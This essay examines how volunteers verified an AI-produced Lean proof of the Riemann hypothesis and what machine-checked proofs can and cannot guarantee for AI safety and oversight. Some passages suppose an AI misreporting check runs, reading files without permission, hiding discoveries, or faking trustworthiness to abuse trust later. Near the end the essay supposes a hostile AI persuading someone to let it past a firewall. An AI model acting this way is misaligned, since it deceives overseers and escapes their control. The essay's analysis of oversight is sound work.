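The underscores stand for assumptions that don't need a name. Each assumption makes the theorem weaker, so a reader has to check that none of them excludes too much. The numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on are the *trivial zeros*, which mathematicians have always excluded from the hypothesis. The code uses n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and the trivial zeros start at −2. Zeta has no value at 1, but a Lean function must return a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns it one. The theorem excludes 1 so that this assigned value can't affect it.

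Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so `1 / 2` would be 0 if 1 and 2 were natural numbers. Here Lean compares the result with `s.re`, a real number, so it treats 1 and 2 as real numbers too, and `1 / 2` is one half.

The remaining term is `riemannZeta`, which depends on many layers of other definitions. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, and the project that added the hypothesis to Mathlib had also used the theory of zeta and related functions to prove a classical theorem of Dirichlet about primes. A badly wrong definition would probably have hindered that proof.

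Another result allows a judge to avoid zeta altogether. Maier reports that people combined Alpöge's theorem with an existing Lean formalisation to prove Robin's inequality, which is known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. It says that for every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than

e^γ × n × ln(ln n), where e^γ is about 1.781

For example, the divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, just under the limit in Robin's inequality of about 39,878. The divisors of 5,040 add up to 19,344, over its limit of about 19,237. Understanding the inequality requires only school mathematics and one constant, and its proof has passed a full comparator run. If `riemannZeta` had been some easier function, it's hard to see how anyone could have derived Robin's inequality from the theorem.

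Alpöge's code also proves four theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to zeta and describe how primes are spread among different remainders. The statements of these theorems needed closer reading because they were in a file that came with the proof. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a map of the code, explains that they say any zero of such a function with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part one half. This is the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but many mathematicians use "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for a claim about much larger families of functions. The communities' certificate covers only the original hypothesis.

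### Compiling 175,187 files

Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, had compiled every file without an error by 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement. By the next day dozens of people had done the same, and they all got the same export of the raw proof. They could confirm this by comparing *hashes*, short file fingerprints that almost certainly change if even one character does. The export is 61.6 gigabytes, or 7.7 compressed.

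Matching hashes rule out a fault on one person's computer, but malicious code in the proof could have affected every computer in the same way. For example, it could have changed Mathlib's definition of zeta during the build. Sutherland therefore compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files on his machine with the official ones and found them byte-for-byte identical. Maier describes a further build, in a sandbox with no network access, that produced the same export.

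### Comparing the theorems

To answer the third question, volunteers wrote a short challenge file that stated the Riemann hypothesis and imported only Mathlib. Comparator checked that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the one in the challenge. A separate program, con-leche, got the same result for all five theorems in its `--compare` mode.

Sutherland also exported the challenge himself, and his export matched one that other volunteers had published. This protects against a mistake or trick in the challenge, which would undermine the rest of the check. The five theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, as Sutherland had reported.

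### What the kernels reported

For the fourth question, people ran as many kernels as they could. When Sutherland updated his log at 22:05 UTC on 20 November, the results were as follows:

| Program | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | the 175,187 compiled files | accepted all |
| nanoda | the export | accepted, after 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in the export | accepted, after 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
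| lean4lean | the 175,187 compiled files | accepted all, five of them on a second attempt |
| con-leche and con-ron, as shipped with Lean 4.36 | the export | declined |
| lean4lean, as shipped with Lean 4.36 | the proof's core library | could not read it |
| Lean's official kernel, in two versions | the export | still running |
| Comparator, full run | the challenge and the export | statements and axioms passed, kernels still running |

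Nanoda and con-leche both accepted the proof. These results are the most informative, because nanoda is independent of the official kernel and con-leche is verified. Both checkers read the export, so no code in the proof could interfere with them.

lean4lean's five failures were time-outs. It gives up after a fixed number of steps, and five files contained long computations that their author had left to the kernel. They passed once Sutherland raised the limit. This is a legitimate repair because extra time doesn't change the rules a checker applies.

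The older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the proof because it uses one inductive type whose constructor takes a function that returns members of the same type, and they didn't support such types. The newest con-leche does, and con-ron had also accepted the proof by the time the communities published their certificate.

The unfinished runs are harder to dismiss. Buzzard had recommended comparator with its `--paranoid` option for the last two questions, and said he was waiting for the comparator run. According to Maier, neither that run's kernel stage nor the official kernel's run on the full export had produced a verdict by the morning of 22 November. Yet the certificate, published the day before, lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. Perhaps the communities were counting its earlier check of the compiled files. Either way, they certified the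 proof before the strictest standard test had finished. That was reasonable given what nanoda and con-leche had reported, but it relied on the communities knowing how much weight to give each program.

### A proof 230 times shorter

Volunteers also tried to shorten the proof. They found that the final argument uses only 6.6% of the code, while the rest builds the mathematics it needs. Jay (2026), a reporter for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, writes in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that removing everything the final theorems didn't use cut the code by only about 8%, and that the trimmed version never compiled.

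On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a complete rewrite made with Claude. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and a more readable edition has about 300,000. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine. Jay reports that the compact edition takes one or two hours on an ordinary computer with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, if Mathlib is already compiled.

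A full paranoid run on this version finished the next day. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it took five hours. Comparator confirmed all five statements, which are identical to the original ones, and all six kernels accepted the proof. Waterloo's computers don't allow comparator's sandbox, so Rubinstein ran comparator without it, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs had the same result.

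For someone who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, this settles what the unfinished runs left open. The compact rewrite also makes it harder to hide an exploit, because a person reading eight hours a day at ten seconds a line could finish it in less than a month, compared with more than 16 years for the original.

### Who relied on what

A number theorist like Rubinstein can tell whether the statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, and he published an explanation of why all five statements do. His expertise helped much less in judging the proof. He compiled the original, audited its axioms and ran two kernels on it, which someone from another field could also have done.

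Another proof announced on the same day shows how experts check a proof without a kernel. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that also claimed to prove the generalised hypothesis. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts that about eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Those readers at least had an argument they could examine, whereas they could do little with Alpöge's proof except check the statement and run programs.

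Lean experts know what can go wrong around the kernel, such as a tampered library or a redefined symbol, and can tell whether a checker that declines a file has found a problem. But most of them rely on number theorists to confirm that Mathlib's zeta function is the right one, and on the kernels' developers for the final verdict.

Other people only reran the checks. Neal McBurnett had done this with the Lean proofs in OpenAI's October release, "not that I understood any of them", he writes in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026). To do the same for the original Riemann proof, someone can download Sutherland's export and run comparator with about 100 gigabytes of memory, or con-leche with about 50. Much like a weak judge, they don't have to trust the export, but they do have to trust the challenge, unless they write their own, and rely on someone else to tell them what it means.

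All three kinds of judge may also have relied on Claude. Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Anthropic's Claude Code to run their checks, and Claude wrote con-leche. A dishonest model could report a successful run that never happened. Nothing suggests this occurred, and the many separate reports make it very unlikely. Still, a cautious judge should type the commands personally or use another company's model.

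### Accepting it before anyone could explain it

On the day of the announcement, Konstantin Kakaes predicted in Quanta that if the Lean code passed, mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it. That is largely what happened. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything "fishy" was "approximately zero". Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available, but thought it would take years to distil the ideas. Buzzard told The Register, as quoted by McBurnett, that "at the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

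Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how "digested" they were, and put the Riemann proof last because it existed only in Lean. By contrast, human experts had already worked through an earlier AI proof, of a partial version of the hypothesis in October, when Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on it.

Some philosophers think "accept" is the wrong word. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand. Their objection is about what mathematicians should want from a proof, and it gives no reason to doubt that the theorem is true.

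People have begun to explain the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three steps:

1. For certain weighted sums over the primes, number theory gives an upper limit that holds throughout arbitrarily late ranges of numbers.
2. A zero with real part greater than one half would make such a sum break the limit, so there is no such zero.
3. The relevant zeros come in pairs, mirrored across the line where the real part is one half. If there are none to the right of the line, there are none to the left either.

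Steps 2 and 3 use well-understood methods, and volunteers have checked them separately in Lean with the upper limit as an explicit assumption. Nearly all the difficulty is in step 1, which draws on a large part of modern number theory.

Rubinstein wrote his own guide with Claude and two other AI systems. The 22 November version, which is 265 pages long, derives the Riemann hypothesis from an inequality about sums over prime powers. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses but proves none of them outright, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for those.

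The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but did not award the prize. The institute acknowledged that it wrote the rules when formal verification was far less developed, but it intends to keep their principles, which concern correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", and it sees value in an unhurried evaluation. *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, a fact-checking page by plusbeauxjours, gives the waiting period for the prize as two years after publication. Alpöge plans a proper write-up, so the wait has presumably not begun.

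### Checking a billion lines

The Riemann proof was close to the limit of what volunteers could check in a day. The 50-million-line project that de Moura mentions, on the General Courtade–Kumar theorem, is already about three times as long, and the proposed billion-line libraries would be far longer still. If the costs grow in proportion to the number of lines, Sutherland's figures imply roughly the following:

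| | Riemann proof, 17.4 million lines | 50 million lines | 1 billion lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the export | 61.6 GB | 180 GB | 3.5 TB |
| Memory for con-leche | 50 GB | 140 GB | 2.9 TB |
| con-leche on 64 threads | 3 minutes | 9 minutes | 3 hours |
| nanoda on 80 threads | 28 minutes | 80 minutes | 27 hours |

The running times are manageable, but few people have access to a machine with terabytes of memory. The official kernel would also be a problem because it uses only one thread. Its run on the Riemann export had not produced a result after more than a day, so checking a billion lines could take months.

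De Moura's proposal to recheck only what has changed would help with a library that grows a little each day, but not with a proof that arrives all at once, as Alpöge's did. In that case, a judge could ask the prover for a shorter proof, now that Sernau and Claude have shown how much shorter a second version can be.

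## What a checked theorem does not tell an overseer

Once the kernels had accepted the Riemann proof, an overseer knew that one proposition followed from Lean's axioms, but not why it was true. Acceptance also doesn't indicate that a theorem matters, since a kernel accepts 2 + 2 = 4.

Overseers who can't read the Lean code will probably read a summary of it, which the kernel doesn't check. The summary may describe a different argument from the formal one, as one of the lemmas in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper did, or exaggerate what the theorem is good for. If the same AI system wrote the proof and the summary, people may trust the summary because the proof passed.

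A kernel's acceptance of a proof also doesn't show what else the prover did. Suppose an AI system spends a week on a theorem and uses some of that time to copy files it has no permission to read. Its proof term can be identical to an honest system's, and the kernel will accept it. The system might also have found a way to break a common encryption scheme and not reported it. A valid proof doesn't reveal the system's intentions either, since a system that wants to gain people's trust and abuse it later has good reason to submit valid proofs.

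### What "VERIFIED" means

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) makes the classic case for caring about these omissions. It describes a proof as a message that a mathematician explains to a colleague at a blackboard, circulates in draft and submits to referees. If readers believe it, they restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other work. Hardly anyone understood Paul Cohen's technique of forcing when he introduced it in set theory in 1964. It became more convincing as others connected it with familiar ideas and found uses for it, and by 1979 graduate students learned it routinely.

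De Millo and colleagues also describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then got the American result by a different method, and the Japanese group reconsidered. De Millo and colleagues conclude that a proof by itself adds little confidence. The story now looks more like an argument for kernels, because a sound kernel could not have accepted formal versions of both proofs.

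"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) is mainly a critique of program verification. In its hypothetical example, a programmer feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED". The programmer then knows that the program meets its formal specification, but not "to what extent it is reliable, dependable, trustworthy, safe". Someone had to turn an informal need into that specification, and a formal proof can't cover this step. Real specifications can also be messy. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, used more than 3,000 rates of pay.

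De Millo and colleagues add that a specification is a useful test only if people write it independently of the program. If they revise it whenever the program fails, they no longer have an independent standard. A judge has the same problem when an AI prover adjusts its definitions until it can prove something.

They also warn of a "Titanic effect", in which people who believe a system can't fail remove its safeguards, which makes any failure much worse. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, made no special provision for handling errors because they expected verified programs not to have any.

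Some of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's (1979) predictions were wrong. They thought that no verifier would ever print "VERIFIED" for a complex, real-life program, but people have since verified an operating system kernel, and AI agents have proved security properties of Signal's reference library. In *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) quotes a colleague of the editor Harry Lewis who accused the 1979 paper of polemical overreach. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who had answered the paper in a *Letter to the Editor*, considers its observations excellent but its conclusions wrong.

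The Titanic effect remains a good warning for overseers of AI. A laboratory that sees a model produce thousands of valid proofs might start to monitor the model's other behavior less closely, although the proofs give it no reason to.

### Understanding as the aim

William Thurston argues in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians exist to advance human understanding, and that theorems are only part of this. Many mathematicians were unhappy when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a huge computation to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Thurston thought few of them seriously doubted the result. They wanted to understand it as well as know that it was true. He compares this to printing the first 10,000 primes and finding that you didn't really want the list.

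As a young man, Thurston quickly proved major theorems about foliations, a subject in geometry, and wrote them up in a style that few people could follow. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field, although plenty of interesting questions remained. Thurston had assumed that people wanted answers, but he learned that they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves and get credit for theorems of their own.

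The same thing could happen on a larger scale if AI systems settle the main questions of a field in code that nobody reads. This would matter even to an overseer who cares only about truth, because somebody has to know what the Monster group or a cycle class map is to check a formal statement about it. If people stop studying a subject, eventually nobody will be able to check such statements.

Thurston called formalising mathematics by computer "a very big but very worthwhile project" and thought that people were usually not very good at checking formal correctness, though he is sometimes quoted as though he opposed formal proof. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that readers often forget why he wrote the essay. He was defending his work after Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used it as an example of speculative mathematics.

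In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praised the essay but complained that it steered the discussion away from "truth in advertising" in published research. An overseer of AI has to start with their concern, because understanding an argument for a false theorem isn't much use.

The mathematician Efim Zelmanov goes further than Thurston. In his part of Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues' *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2024), he writes that if a computer approved a proof in which he saw no big ideas, he would probably keep working on the problem "as if a computer blessing did not exist". That makes sense for someone looking for ideas, but an engineer who only needs to know whether an algorithm always gives the right answer could stop once the computer approved the proof.

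### Formalising too fast

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (October 2026), Avigad and six other formalisation experts worry that companies will formalise known mathematics as fast as possible and leave behind libraries that nobody uses. All seven use proof assistants and welcome AI, so they don't object to machine-checked proofs in general.

This had already happened on a small scale. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in higher dimensions, while another team was still working on its own project on them. The other team found that the AI's code was not worth the effort of cleaning up, so they threw it away and did the work properly, still with a lot of help from AI.

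Most of the value of formalising a result such as Fermat's Last Theorem lies in what mathematicians can do with the formal version afterwards. Avigad and colleagues think that a bad formalisation of known results is worse than none. They fear that a failed attempt to formalise everything could waste millions of dollars, discourage good research and make it hard for anyone to try again, and that the damage could last decades. The prediction about decades is speculative, because they give a few examples rather than evidence about mathematics as a whole.

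A poor library would also make a weak judge's work harder, because somebody would have to read its hastily written definitions before relying on any theorem that uses them.

Avigad and colleagues also report that mathematicians were angry about how OpenAI obtained its Navier–Stokes result and questioned whether it had properly credited the ideas. The Lean proof can't settle either complaint. They praise other AI work, including OpenAI's on the unit distance conjecture and Anthropic's on the density of the zeta function's zeros, because it helped people understand the subject and mathematicians later built on it.

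### When readers miss the mistake

A kernel is much better than human readers at the narrow task of checking whether a theorem is true. Bayer and colleagues describe a theorem about complex functions that Noel Baker, a leading figure in the field, published in 1970. Other mathematicians relied on it and adapted its method. About half a century later, Julien Duval noticed a flaw in the proof. Lasse Rempe and David Sixsmith then showed that an important step is false even for the function e<sup>z</sup> + z, and that Baker's approach can't be repaired. His theorem is an open question again, as are several results that depended on it, some of them 35 years old.

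People had read Baker's theorem, used it and generalised its method, which is much of the process that De Millo and colleagues recommend. This use made the theorem seem more secure and spread its mistake to other papers. A sound kernel would have rejected the false step the first time anyone tried to formalise it.

Nobody knows exactly how common such mistakes are. In his part of Bayer and colleagues' article, Lamport says there is evidence that about a third of published, refereed mathematics papers contain significant errors. Even if the true figure were much lower, readers would still be less reliable than a well-tested kernel.

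People can still explain a proof after it has been certified. With the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers and AI systems produced a much shorter version and the beginnings of an explanation within a week. The certificate probably helped, because people knew they weren't working on a false proof. They could also remove part of the code and rerun the kernel to see whether the argument needed it.

The explanation may never come, though, because AI systems can produce certified theorems faster than people can study them, and companies get most of the publicity when they announce a result. An overseer can reasonably accept a theorem before it is explained, but has to keep asking for the explanation.

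### Provably safe systems

Some AI safety researchers hope to use small proof checkers for much more than mathematics. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, start from the fact that no AI system, however intelligent, can prove something false. They propose requiring powerful systems to supply a proof that their code or planned action meets a specification. People would control the specification, with help from AI, and a small program would check the proof.

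The proposed checker is modeled on a 300-line program for Metamath, a proof assistant with very simple rules. An AI system could write the code and the proof, but never the checker. This is proof-carrying code on a much larger scale. Secure computer chips would run only programs that came with a proof.

They illustrate this with a terrorist group that uses AI to design a deadly virus, pays a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. In their scheme, the AI system couldn't produce the design without proving it safe for humans, and the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would also require proofs.

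Under Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, a neural network would learn a task, and other AI tools would turn what it had learned into ordinary code that people can reason about. They don't expect anyone to verify a large network directly. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which a tool extracted a Python program for addition from a trained network. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for verified software, to prove that the program adds every pair of numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training data. Addition is an ideal case because everyone agrees on the right answer. A specification for good medical advice would be far harder to write.

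Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only path to safety. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a statement has a proof if it holds in every situation that fits the axioms. They conclude that if no proof of a system's safety exists, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a malicious AI may find it.

This is a good argument for a computer program whose possible states the axioms describe completely. For a physical device, a missing proof may only mean that the description is incomplete. If the description leaves out temperature, nobody can prove that a chip won't overheat, even if the chip never would.

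### A model, a specification and a proof

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a broader version of the idea. They include guarantees that limit the probability of harm as well as proofs that harm can't happen. Every guarantee needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, and a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then establishes that the system meets the specification in the model. Here is how this might work for a self-driving car when the guarantee is a formal proof:

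| Part | For a self-driving car | What a kernel can establish |
|---|---|---|
| World model | how other drivers, pedestrians and the weather behave | that the description is well formed |
| Safety specification | rules about collisions and lawful driving | that the rules are well formed |
| Proof | an argument that the car obeys the rules in the model | that the argument is valid |

Dalrymple and colleagues write that people need not understand the system or the proof, only the verifier's simple code. This is true for the last row. For the other two rows, people also have to understand the model and the specification, or have some other reason to trust them.

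### What the kernel can't check

A safety proof shows that a system is safe if the world behaves as the model says. Suppose a model assumes that the wind never exceeds 50 kilometres an hour, and someone proves from it that a drone won't crash. In gusts of 80, the theorem is still true, but the drone may crash. If the model's assumptions contradict each other, any statement follows from them, including that every drone is safe.

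Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, describes how engineers used formal verification to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The guarantee covered software bugs, but it did not rule out a faulty transistor or ensure a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. Eliminating the software risk alone would still have left about 40% of missions failing.

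Biology is much harder to model. Dickson argues that to predict exactly what a new virus would do to someone, a program would have to simulate the virus and the person's body over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

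A commenter on Dickson's essay calls this criticism unfair to Dalrymple and colleagues, who suggest machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. Their proposal is much more realistic, because a program can compare a DNA sequence with a list, and people can prove things about programs. But the guarantee would cover only the pathogens on the list, and the terrorists in Tegmark and Omohundro's scenario were designing a new one.

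Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the general objection. One of their answers is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that it goes wrong is at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for n steps should be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in ten thousand, this gives about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. The formula is useful for planning, but someone still has to estimate ε from evidence about the world, and a kernel can't check that estimate.

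They also argue that if an AI system can predict the world well enough to carry out a dangerous plan, it must be possible to build a sufficiently accurate model. This argument is less convincing because an attacker needs to predict only what happens along one route, whereas a safety proof has to cover every route the attacker might take.

Their best answer is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions, and a formal model at least makes them explicit and open to criticism. Hatfield-Dodds replies that the model only moves the problem, and that the time would be better spent thinking directly about what could go wrong. Which approach is better probably depends on the system. An explicit model is very useful when it's short enough to examine, as the description of a processor may be, but much less useful when it has to describe human society.

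Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that anyone can prove much about a modern AI model itself. Even a small one has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Models also round their arithmetic, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic would be about a different system from the one that runs.

### From gatekeepers to firewalls

The largest practical test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple started at ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research. Its original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to limit the risks from other AI agents. The goal was guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

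In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple announced that the programme would stop funding specialised AI systems because he expected general models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. It would instead concentrate on tools for modelling and proof, and his leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. He also expected feedback from a trusted kernel to be harder for AI systems to exploit than ordinary software tests, since a proof has to cover every case.

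In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers now seems less likely to come in time. The programme moved £18 million from training AI models to developing tools. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where there is good evidence that verification helps. An earlier American programme put verified components into real systems, including a crewed helicopter, and they withstood sustained attacks by testers.

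The revised plan responds to the objection about models. Ammann writes that as AI systems do more of the proving, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and awkward cases. It also calls for monitors that compare the model with what actually happens. In the drone example, a monitor could detect that the wind had passed 50 kilometres an hour and make the drone land. Another problem is showing outsiders that a proof applies to the system in use and not to some other version of it.

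A kernel is much better suited to checking proofs about firewalls than about viruses. A firewall accepts or rejects messages according to exact rules, so a proof about it can leave out most of the outside world. Despite the title of his talk, Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't think it can replace work on making AI systems themselves safe. A verified firewall could stop a hostile AI system from getting through a particular connection, but the system could still try to persuade someone to let it in.
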